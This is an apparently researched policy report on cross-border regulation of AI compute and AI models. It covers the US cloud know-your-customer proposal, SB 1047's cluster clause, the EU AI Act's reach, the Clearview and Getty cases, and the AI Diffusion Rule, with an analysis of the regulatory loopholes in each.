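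This test comes from banking and is designed to identify people, whereas the headquarters test in US chip controls applies to companies. If five founders in Shanghai each owned 20 percent of the parent, none of them would reach 25 percent. The provider would then have to decide who exercises control, which is a vaguer test, and might record the name of a chief executive. The rule's minimum list did not include the ultimate parent company or the location of its headquarters, which is the fact the chip rules depend on. A competent compliance officer would probably find out anyway, but a provider could comply with the rule without recording that location.

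The proposal required providers to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. To determine which customers were foreign, a provider had to do "reasonable due diligence" on any customer's claim to be American. It then had to form a "reasonable belief" about the foreign customer's true identity, through documents or by other means. Each provider could design its own procedure according to the risks of its business, but had to specify in advance when it would refuse, restrict or close an account that it could not verify.

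A US provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification program of the same standard, which made the provider responsible for checks on customers it had never dealt with. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to correct problems, it had to end the relationship within 30 days.

**Reports on AI training.** A provider had 15 days to report a transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign person training a covered model. The report had to identify the customer and its ultimate beneficial owner, and give the estimated number of operations, the expected dates of the run and the type of chip. It also had to cover how the developer protected the model's weights and any security breaches in the past four years. BIS gave several examples of reportable transactions, including an American company investing in a foreign one partly with cloud credits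 that the foreign company is likely to use to train a covered model. A run could also become reportable partway through if the model turned out to be more capable than planned. BIS did not propose a numerical threshold, but said it would publish the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed.

A report would not have stopped the training, and the provider did not need to wait for an answer before supplying the chips.

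The Secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for foreign persons in a particular country, after finding that they used or resold American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. Before choosing a measure, the Secretary would have to consider its effects on legitimate business and on the competitiveness of US providers. A ban would last up to a year unless renewed, and providers would have at least 180 days to carry it out, which is slow against hackers who change servers within hours. The power would also have been of little use against the Shanghai company, because training a commercial language model is not malicious cyber activity.

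A provider could get an exemption from the identity checks by persuading the Secretary that it had a good programme for detecting and preventing abuse. BIS would consider how well the provider spotted warning signs, whether it cooperated with law enforcement, and whether it took part in an industry effort to share data. Exempt providers would still have to report AI training.

This is a sensible trade for hacking, because a provider that quickly notices an attack may do more good than one that keeps a copy of a customer's passport. It makes much less sense for chip controls. Abuse teams look for signs such as stolen credit cards and attack traffic, which a Chinese company training a model under a paid contract does not produce. The largest American clouds, which own many advanced chips, also have the most resources to build an abuse programme, so they were probably among the most likely to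 qualify. They might then have had no duty to identify a foreign customer whose training run was too small to report.

**The cost.** BIS estimated the total at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mostly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would cover. Its low figure assumed 25 providers. For the high figure it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, while admitting that most of them probably did not resell IaaS. BIS said it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. (It also put the government's own cost at $409,200, although the numbers it gave for staff, hours and wages multiply to about $1.02 million.)

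### The Shanghai company under the proposal

In the original example, the Singapore subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s from a Malaysian operator that owns its machines. The proposed rule would not have applied to the operator, because it is not a US person and does not resell an American company's service. The chips' American origin would not have changed this, although export controls still apply to the chips in Malaysia.

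Small changes in the arrangement would have changed the answer:

| Who rents the chips to the Singapore subsidiary | Identity check? | Report on a large training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian operator with its own machines | No | No |
| Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud, with its own machines | No | No |
| Malaysian reseller of an American cloud's capacity | Yes, by the reseller | Yes, through the American provider |
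| American cloud company directly, in Malaysia or Virginia | Yes, unless exempt | Yes |

The second row is the most important gap. An American company that wanted to avoid the checks could have placed both the machines and the customer contracts in a local subsidiary. The chips, the building and the engineers could all stay the same. This fits the narrow definition of regulatory arbitrage almost perfectly, and the cost would have been modest for a company that already had subsidiaries in the region. (If the subsidiary merely resold capacity that belonged to its American parent, it might have counted as a foreign reseller, so the ownership of the machines would have mattered a good deal.)

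In the last two rows, the provider would have learned that a company registered in Singapore intended to use the chips from Shanghai, but it could still have rented them to that company. However, the proposal treated every foreign customer alike, so the parent could not have avoided the checks by setting up its subsidiary in Ireland instead.

### The objections and the replies

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. BIS has apparently never answered the comments, because an agency normally does so when it issues a final rule, and BIS has not issued one. But many of the objections had already come up in 2021, and BIS replied to those in the proposal. Egan and Heim had anticipated some of the others in their paper.

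The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade group of cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, asked the Department to withdraw the proposal, in large part because of its cost. Most of its members are small and medium-sized businesses. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), the group argued that "software that is not predefined" could describe almost anything that people upload, including a blog. It said that an official business category with over 17,000 firms was a better guide to the rule's reach than BIS's figure of 25. BIS estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and, by the coalition's account, cost $39. The coalition thought this was far too low. A survey of banks had found costs of $500 to $4,500 per review. A provider with 1,000 new foreign accounts a year would spend $39,000 at the lower estimate and at least $500,000 at the banks' rates.

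The bank figures are probably too high for this purpose, because they come from Fenergo, which sells compliance software to banks, and because a bank's review of a corporate client usually covers much more than identity. But the coalition was right that BIS did not have a good idea of how many companies and accounts were involved. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company could need at least a year of engineering work and over $1 million just to set up a program. BIS had tried to limit such costs by letting providers match their checks to their risks and letting American resellers adopt a larger provider's program. The coalition replied, in effect, that this flexibility helped little because providers had not been told what would be enough and faced a penalty of $250,000 per violation if they guessed wrong.

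Egan and Heim answered the cost objection better by proposing to check only the largest customers thoroughly. Few customers train models at the scale of GPT-4, and a developer spending tens of millions of dollars can afford the cost of some paperwork. This argument supports their scheme but does little to defend BIS's proposal, which also applied to free trials.

On privacy, the coalition warned that providers would have to collect personal details from everyone, including Americans, to find out who was foreign. It was especially worried about people under repressive governments, who rely on VPNs and similar services and would have to identify themselves or lose access. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, added that European regulators already distrusted American clouds because of the CLOUD Act (Voci 2024). It said a new American programme that collected Europeans'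 names and IP addresses could endanger the agreement that lets companies move personal data across the Atlantic.

BIS had told earlier commenters that the information was either unprotected by privacy law or covered by an exception. It also proposed to restrict access to the records and required methods such as encryption to protect them. These responses do not really address the coalition's concern about dissidents, who are endangered by the very existence of the records. A high threshold would help here too, since hardly any dissidents rent thousands of AI chips.

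Both groups expected the rule to drive customers to foreign clouds, but neither estimated how many would leave. The Chamber was particularly concerned about Chinese providers, which it accused of selling below cost in emerging markets, and about European governments that wanted to favour local companies. BIS's main concession was to require the Secretary to weigh the competitive harm before imposing a ban, but this does not reduce the burden of the ordinary checks. Excluding foreign subsidiaries from the rule may have reduced the harm more, by letting American companies compete abroad on equal terms, but it also limited what the government could learn. Egan and Heim accepted that a purely American scheme could push customers away over time, so they wanted other countries to join.

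The Chamber's own suggestion would have created another loophole. Voci asked the Department to limit the checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least to exempt those from allies and from countries that have a free-trade agreement with the United States. Singapore has had such an agreement since 2004, so the Shanghai company's subsidiary there would have been exempt, even though place of establishment is one of the easiest connecting factors to change.

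Both groups also doubted that the checks would stop capable hackers, who can use stolen identities or break into a legitimate customer's account. They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had concluded in September 2023 that such checks were unlikely to reduce abuse. BIS acknowledged similar criticism from 2021 but offered no evidence against it. Its proposal relied on repeated verification, logs of IP addresses and the option of an abuse-prevention programme instead of the checks.

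This criticism applies more to the rule's original purpose than to its use for AI. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s costs about $17.5 million a year. Egan and Heim noted that orders of this size usually go through a sales team, and that the provider already has a reason to check whether the customer can pay. A stolen credit card would not cover such an order, but a well-funded front company might get through, especially if its papers are genuine and it lies only about its purpose. For that reason, Egan and Heim suggested that government investigators carry out spot checks.

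The i2Coalition said that IaaS providers cannot see what their customers run, so their reports on AI training would have to rely on what customers told them. It asked BIS to allow this. It also objected that BIS intended to define the covered models later without asking for comments, although the definition would determine who had to report. This seems a fair complaint, since a provider could not estimate its burden without knowing roughly how many of its customers the threshold would cover.

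Voci suggested a threshold of 10^26 operations on export-controlled chips within about three months, which a provider could observe. Reaching it would take roughly 13,000 H100s running continuously at their rated speed, or over 30,000 at 40 percent of that speed, a more realistic rate for training. The time limit is a good idea because it would exclude customers who reach a large total slowly through ordinary use. But it would also have given developers an obvious way to avoid reporting, by spreading a run over four months. Voci wanted the provider to report only the amount and type of computing power, and said a federal law on stored communications might prohibit it from disclosing customer records at all.

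Several trade associations joined the i2Coalition in a letter asking Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to reconsider the proposal.

### The cluster clause in California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed its own customer identification requirement as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Most of the public argument concerned the bill's duties for developers. The identification requirement, which drew less attention, applied to anyone operating a computing cluster, defined in the bill as having fast internal connections and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Biden's temporary test used the same capacity, which equals about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed.

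The operator's duties applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, generally one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator had to obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and contact information, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to log IP addresses, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computing promptly.

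The bill was closer to Egan and Heim's scheme than the federal proposal was in two respects. It applied to both American and foreign customers, so the operator did not have to work out who was foreign, and it exempted small customers. Its shutdown requirement also filled a gap in the federal reporting duty, under which a provider could report a run and still let it continue. But the bill did not require the operator to identify beneficial owners, so the operator could have recorded a Singapore subsidiary as its customer without checking who owned it. With only 1,000 H100s, the Shanghai company would have been far below the threshold anyway.

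Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because he objected to rules that singled out the largest and most expensive models. The AI safety law that California adopted a year later has no comparable clause on clusters.

### The proposal after January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left in place Order 13984, which he had issued himself. The revocation removed the stated basis for the reports on AI training and for most of the duties concerning foreign resellers. BIS could still use Order 13984 to require identity checks on foreign customers and to ban accounts. It might also be able to justify some checks on resellers' customers, because the order mentions sub-lessees as well as lessees, but it would need to make a new case for them.

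The proposal still seems to be pending, with no final rule and no formal withdrawal. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records no event after the comment period ended in April 2024. As of December 2026, American cloud providers apparently still have no general duty to verify who their foreign customers are. Export licences have imposed narrower duties, including conditions on remote access to certain chips sold to China (Federal Register, 2026). For data centres in third countries, BIS eventually chose a licence requirement that depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explain. An operator has to find out who owns its customer to apply that test.

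## 2023 to 2026: European and British rules when the servers are elsewhere

While the American proposals aimed to find out who was renting computers, the European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies mainly to companies that market AI in the EU or whose AI produces results that people use there, so a developer can't avoid it by renting servers in Malaysia. European data protection law can apply even to a company with no customers in Europe, if it monitors people there. Copyright law still depends on where someone makes a copy, which helped a London company defend an image generator that it said it had trained on servers abroad.

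### Who the AI Act covers

The Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as GPT-4, can perform many different tasks. A system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot built on GPT-4. A provider is a company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is a company or public body that uses a system in its work.

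*Article 2*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated text, brings in three main groups:

- Providers who place a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Placing something on the market means making it available there for the first time, and free products count.
- Deployers who are established or located in the EU.
- Providers and deployers in a third country, if people use the output of their AI system in the EU.

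If the Shanghai company in the earlier example trains a model on its rented chips in Malaysia and sells access to it in Germany, it has the same duties as a company that trained its model in Paris. Moving the work to another data centre or signing the contracts through the Singapore subsidiary would not change those duties, though it might change which company counts as the provider.

The rule on output deals with outsourcing, as Recital 22 explains. (A recital is an introductory paragraph that courts use to interpret a law, but it doesn't create duties.) A company in the EU might hire a contractor outside the EU to do work using a high-risk AI system. The contractor could lawfully receive data from the EU, process it abroad and send back only the result.

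For instance, a German employer might send 10,000 job applications to a contractor in India, which ranks them with software and sends back a list of names. The Act covers the contractor and the software's maker only because of the output rule, since nobody has marketed the software in Europe and the employer never operates it.

Article 2 refers to output that "is used" in the EU, while the recital refers to output that "is intended to be used" there. If a Brazilian bank's software writes a credit report and the customer later shows it to a landlord in Lisbon, the Act seems to cover the bank under the article's wording but not under the recital's. The article is binding, but a court might well read it in light of the recital, since the bank cannot control where its customers take their reports.

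The output rule also applies only to AI systems. A company has duties as the provider of a general-purpose model only if it places the model on the EU market. If the Indian contractor had trained its own model and used it only in-house, the output rule would cover its ranking software, but the duties for model providers would probably not apply.

### Duties of a model provider outside the EU

The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53* requires model providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

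The Act presumes that a model belongs in this stricter class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops. The count is cumulative and has no geographical limit, so a developer who splits a training run between Malaysia and Virginia must add the two parts together. The Shanghai company's 1,000 H100s would reach 10^25 operations in about 116 days at full speed, or about 290 days at 40 percent of full speed. Its model could therefore fall into the EU's stricter class, although the same chips would have needed years to reach the American reporting threshold of 10^26.

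However, the EU depends heavily on the developer for the number of operations used in training. The AI Act doesn't require a cloud provider to report large training runs or identify its customers. Egan and Heim's scheme would have given a regulator the provider's bills as a second source for the number of operations.

A model provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the representative to check that the provider has completed the required paperwork, keep the technical documentation for ten years and answer the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 22* contains a similar duty for providers of high-risk systems.

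The representative gives officials a contact in Europe but little more. Article 54 does not make the representative pay the provider's fines. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and inform the AI Office. This gives the office a useful warning, but it may leave a provider in serious trouble with nobody in Europe to answer for it.

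### What applies in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's high-risk rules shortly before most of the Act was due to apply. The technical standards that companies needed for those rules were late, and so were many of the national authorities. The regulation left the duties of model providers in place and added two bans.

| Rule | Date from which it applies |
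|---|---|
| Original bans, for example on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of model providers, including the EU representative | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Commission's power to fine model providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Bans on AI for sexual images of real people without consent and for child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
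| High-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Indian contractor is already within the Act's scope, but because recruitment is a high-risk use, the delay means its main duties don't begin until December 2027. Until then, regulators can enforce very little under the rule on output in the kind of case the EU wrote it for.

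The Omnibus also changed who enforces the Act. National authorities were going to supervise most AI systems, but the AI Office now has sole authority over most systems that run on a model from the same corporate group, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. This should reduce arbitrage within the EU. A foreign company might have picked the location of its subsidiary or representative to get the supervisor it wanted, and that location now matters less for many of the largest developers.

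When supervising these systems, the AI Office can order a company to provide access to a system and can impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. A company with worldwide sales of €3.65 billion a year could owe up to €500,000 for each day it refused. The Office can also inspect systems remotely. Although companies anywhere in the world can have duties under the Act, officials may enter business premises only if these are "located in the Union".

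### How to stay outside the Act

The simplest way to avoid the Act is not to sell in Europe. If the Shanghai company trains its model in Malaysia and serves only Chinese customers, the Act doesn't apply to it. It probably wouldn't apply even if the company rented its chips in Finland, because the Act's reach doesn't depend on server location and Article 2 excludes development work before a product reaches the market. The Act wouldn't require the Finnish operator to ask what the company was training.

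This limit is sensible for a law that mostly regulates products. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about the most dangerous models, because a model can help users carry out cyberattacks on European targets even if its developer never sells it in Europe.

When a company withholds a product from the EU, as Apple and Meta have done, European users escape its risks and lose its benefits. (Some of them may get in anyway by hiding their location.)

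Developers who publish their models for download can try to do the same with a licence. Meta's licences for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models withhold rights from people living in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from licences for some of its Hunyuan models. But a licence doesn't stop people in the excluded places from downloading the files.

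In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission said that if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, it will treat the second company as the model's provider. This makes a company legally responsible for the model, but a small European software company in that position would have to document how Meta or Tencent trained it, and has no way of knowing that in any detail.

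A separate problem is that the German employer could conceal the use of AI, since its list of applicants looks the same whether a person or a program ranked them. The AI Office or a German authority can question the employer, which is within their jurisdiction, but first needs a reason to be suspicious, such as a complaint from a rejected applicant or a tip from someone at the contractor.

A regulator that finds a breach of the AI Act can fine a model provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with offices, bank accounts and paying customers in the EU will probably pay. A company with none of these may decide not to, and the AI Act is too new for anyone to know what happens then. Data protection law has a much longer record, and Clearview AI is its clearest case.

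### Clearview AI and the fines it did not pay

Clearview is an American company that copies photographs of faces from websites and social media and sells access to a searchable database of them. A police officer uploads a picture of a suspect and receives matching photographs, with links to where they appeared. In the Czech report *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces", a reference to the scale of the database), Vlačihová treats the case as a test of Europe's ability to enforce its privacy rights and thinks the test is going badly.

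Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that build face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Clearview seems to fall outside the Act's scope under Article 2, even with millions of Europeans' faces in its database, if it sells only to police forces outside Europe and nobody uses its results in the EU.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers a company established elsewhere if its processing of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU. Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. This test depends on where the people in the data are, which the facial recognition company Clearview can't control. Clearview stopped serving European customers, but it still had the photographs of people in Europe.

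Four EU authorities have fined Clearview. Italy, Greece and France each imposed €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied with its order. The Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024, which brought the total to about €96 million. In Britain, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice ordering it to stop collecting British residents' data and to delete what it had.

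Clearview challenged the British decision and won in October 2023. According to 11KBW (2025), a set of barristers' chambers with members in the case, the First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview was within the GDPR's territorial scope even though it was in America. But the tribunal also held that Clearview's activities were outside the law's material scope, meaning the kinds of activity the law covers. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains that this was because Clearview served only law-enforcement and national-security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors.

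If that ruling had stood, a company could have avoided European privacy law by selling only to foreign governments, even if it scraped the same photographs and ran the same searches.

The Upper Tribunal reversed the decision on 6 October 2025. Its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), records that the lower tribunal reached the right result on territorial scope, though for different reasons, but erred in law on material scope. According to EM Law (2025), the Upper Tribunal reasoned that a private company does not acquire a state's immunity by working for a state. It also reasoned that automatically collecting, sorting and storing public pictures can itself be behavioural monitoring if the aim is to identify or profile people, and that a foreign company can be covered because its tool enables someone else to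 monitor people in Britain.

Under the same reasoning, other AI developers might come under UK law because of what their customers do with their products, even if the developers have no interest in any particular British resident. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends, because Clearview, unlike a company that sells a general-purpose model, built its database to identify people.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had actually broken the law, then in December 2025 allowed the company to appeal first. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three issues on the basis of a court filing by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the Commissioner:

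- whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour
- whether its processing relates to monitoring by its customers
- whether it is exempt because those customers are foreign states

According to Privacy International, Clearview loses the whole appeal if the court finds that it does the monitoring itself, because the company does not claim an exemption for its own activities. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company also argues that an order to delete data could end its business. Presumably this is partly because a photograph from the internet seldom shows where the person lives, so the company would struggle to delete only British residents' data.

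The Court of Appeal had apparently not given judgment by early December 2026, so more than four and a half years after the fine, it was still not finally settled whether Britain had the power to impose it. Even if the Commissioner wins, the lower tribunal would still have to rule on the substance.

None of the five authorities appears to have collected any money. The British fine is still under appeal. According to noyb, an Austrian privacy group, Clearview ignored the EU authorities, and the fines are hard to enforce because American courts generally refuse to collect penalties for foreign governments. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria. A criminal case could make travel to Europe risky for the managers.

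Clearview has been less able to ignore American law. In 2022 it settled an Illinois case by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement that gave class action members a 23 percent stake in the company, then worth about $52 million. The privacy laws in those cases were mostly narrower than the GDPR, but the courts could enforce them against the company.

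European rules can still bind some foreign AI companies. OpenAI and Google earn money in Europe and would lose a good deal if they had to leave, which gives regulators some means of enforcing rules that depend on market access. Clearview had already given up its European customers, so the authorities had little left to threaten. The GDPR's rule on monitoring covers more companies, but the additional ones are mostly those with the least to lose in Europe. A foreign developer that gives its model away for download, with no European office or revenue, could be in much the same position under the AI Act as Clearview is under the GDPR.

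### Getty Images v Stability AI

Server location can still decide a copyright case. British copyright law covers copying in Britain. Training an image generator involves copying because the developer has to download pictures and store them, at least temporarily, on the machines that process them. If those machines are in another country, that country's law applies to the copying.

The photo licensing company Getty Images sued Stability AI in London in 2023, alleging that Stability had used millions of its photographs without permission to train Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Stability is established in London, but it argued that the training had taken place on rented cloud servers abroad. In December 2023 the High Court refused to dismiss the training claim early because some evidence pointed to work in the UK. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped the claim because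 it had not found enough evidence that any training took place in the UK.

Stability, a British company, could train a model on foreign servers and sell it to British customers, and a British court never decided whether the training would have been lawful in Britain. The effect was the same as if Stability had chosen those servers to avoid British copyright law, but nothing suggests that it did. Amazon and its rivals had the chips, and many of those chips were in the United States.

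Getty's remaining copyright claim relied on an older rule against similar avoidance. A publisher who prints pirated books abroad cannot bring them into Britain to sell, because British law prohibits importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy. In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the rule could apply to something intangible, such as a computer file. But she held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it consisted of numerical weights adjusted in training and did not store Getty's photographs.

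Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of the model had generated pictures with imitations of its watermarks. That claim concerned what users in Britain received, so training the model elsewhere was no defence.

In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", so a higher court may overturn her interpretation. A court in Munich took a different view a week after her judgment, in a case that GEMA, a German music-rights society, had brought against OpenAI. It held that a language model that had memorised song lyrics contained copies of them. If that is right, anyone who puts such a model on a German server makes a copy in Germany, and where the developer trained it matters less. The facts of the two cases also differed in part, since the Munich court had evidence that the model could reproduce particular lyrics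 almost word for word.

### Can the EU apply its copyright rules to training abroad?

The AI Act addresses the same problem through copyright. EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for automated analysis unless the owner has reserved that right, usually called an opt-out. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with that law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs. Recital 106 adds that providers should do this "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place.

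Freshfields, a law firm, says the Act's copyright provisions appear intended to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) likewise presents the recital as a measure against regulatory arbitrage. Without it, a developer who trained in Paris would have to leave out a French newspaper that had opted out, while a competitor could copy it in Virginia and sell the better-trained model in Paris.

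The recital could also affect people outside Europe. Developers normally train one model for the whole world, because training a second one is expensive. An American company that followed the recital would usually leave the French newspaper out of the model it sold to Americans too, even if American law allowed the copying.

Copyright scholars have questioned whether the EU can do this. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, calls the reach of these provisions beyond the EU one of the most prominent issues in the debate, and notes that most of the provisions concern training. Training is also the stage that a company can most easily move abroad. Scannell (2025), in *All AIs on the EU AI Act's Copyright Provisions*, raises the same concern about Article 53 and the recital.

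The legal difficulty is that Article 53 requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", and EU copyright law does not cover copying in Virginia. A developer who did all its training there could say that its policy complies perfectly, because there was nothing to comply with. Only the recital suggests otherwise, and a recital can't add a duty that the article doesn't contain. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality*, a blog post, points out that even the recital extends only the copyright policy in this way and does not mention the summary of training content. (The summary probably doesn't need the extension, since Article 53 requires it for any model on the EU market.)

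The best reply is that the EU is setting a condition for selling in Europe, as it does for many other products, and not declaring the American copying illegal. For example, EU law restricts the sale of cosmetics whose ingredients were tested on animals. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that tests outside Europe can trigger this restriction if the seller relies on them to show that the product is safe. On this view, the developer may still copy the newspaper in Virginia as long as it sells the model somewhere other than Europe.

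This is a good argument for the policy, but the cosmetics rule was in the binding part of the law, so the objection seems stronger under the current text. The EU could answer it by moving one sentence from the recital into Article 53, but the Omnibus of July 2026 left that part of the article unchanged.

Even on the EU's own reading, the duty is fairly modest. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 108* reproduces the instruction that the AI Office should check whether a provider has a copyright policy but not assess the training data "work-by-work". A developer whose policy looks adequate and whose software generally respects opt-outs will probably satisfy the Office, even if it has copied some works it should have left out. The owner of one of those works would have to sue under ordinary copyright law and would face Getty's problem of proving where the copying took place.

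## 2025 to mid-2026: licensing data centres by country and by owner

The EU's power over a foreign company depends mostly on whether the company wants European customers. The Shanghai company in the earlier example may not want any, but it does want American chips. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule). It would have required a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions based on the data centre's location and owner. A company would therefore have gained very little by moving from one third country to another. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, which left some doubt about whether part of the older controls had lapsed too.

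### Three tiers and a cap

Commentators described the rule as dividing the world into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies headquartered in these countries could buy unlimited chips for data centres in any of them. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would normally refuse a licence to send chips there, or to send them anywhere else for a company headquartered there. All other countries were in the middle tier, which gave Singapore and Switzerland the same status as Yemen.

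AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, gives each middle-tier country an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) puts the TPP of one H100 at 15,831, so the allocation equals about 49,900 H100s. BIS would generally approve licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it. A country's allocation could double if its government gave the US government suitable assurances.

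Newer chips would have used up the cap faster. Patel and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculate that the cap equals about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. One cloud company could use up a whole country's allocation by investing around $1 billion.

Small orders did not count towards the cap. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s, without a licence, unless it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS applied this limit to the ultimate parent, so a company could not raise it by registering more subsidiaries. Patel and colleagues still called the exception a loophole, because smugglers often buy in small quantities and can use shell companies that conceal their common owner.

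The rule also let operators that passed a security review, called validated end users, build outside the cap. A company from the top tier could get a single authorisation for data centres in most of the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from the middle tier needed a separate authorisation for each country and could install up to about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027.

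The security conditions required operators to meet the standard that the US government sets for clouds holding its most sensitive unclassified data, vet their staff, have no ties to the Chinese military, and house their servers in windowless rooms. Operators with a single-country authorisation also had to give BIS a list of their current customers twice a year. For those operators, the list would have partly served the same purpose as the customer identification rule that BIS had proposed a year earlier and never finished.

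### What a Chinese company could still rent

The Diffusion Rule restricted the training of the most powerful closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, but did not ban renting chips to Chinese companies. The threshold was initially 10^26 training operations. A vetted operator could not rent chips to a company headquartered outside the top tier to train such a model, but could rent them to the same company to run a finished model.

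BIS also put export controls on the weights of these models. Sending them abroad would need a licence, and BIS would apply a presumption of denial if the recipient had its headquarters outside the top tier. The control also covered weights produced in other countries on chips subject to US export rules. This addressed customers who train a model on rented chips, download it and close the account. A cloud provider helping to train such a model for a foreign company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export it, and risked liability for aiding a violation if the customer exported it without a licence. In 2009, BIS had told one provider that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data.

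According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the control did not apply to models whose weights were widely available, or to closed models less powerful than the best open ones. A Chinese developer could therefore escape it by publishing its model. However, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a provider has to decide whether to supply the chips before training starts, when it cannot be sure that the customer will publish the model, so it might refuse.

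None of this would have affected the Shanghai company at its present size. Its 1,000 rented H100s were far too few for a training run of 10^26 operations, and the Malaysian operator could have bought that many chips under the small-order exception. A Chinese company that wanted to rent 50,000 chips from one Malaysian operator would have had much more difficulty. Patel and colleagues thought that leaving some access open was deliberate, because Chinese companies that depend on American clouds are relatively easy to cut off. Schneider, Fist and Heim had made much the same argument in 2023.

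### Allies, Nvidia and Oracle object

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland and the Baltic states were excluded despite their strong support for American security policy, and CSIS expected them to resent this bitterly. The European Commission argued that it was in America's interest to let the whole EU buy chips without limits. CSIS thought that Malaysia would lose the most, since it was on course to become the world's third-largest data-centre country by 2026, partly by serving Chinese tenants. It also worried that countries Washington deliberately kept a generation behind might eventually start building computing systems that did not depend on American chips.

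Nvidia called the rule misguided and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. Oracle's Ken Glueck attacked a draft a week before the rule was published. Glueck (2025) argued in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that ordinary cloud services worldwide use AI chips for harmless purposes, and that few commercial data centres could afford to meet a government security standard. He wanted BIS to regulate only the very large clusters, by finding out who controlled them and who their customers were. Oracle also had a financial stake in the rule, because it planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7 percent limit.

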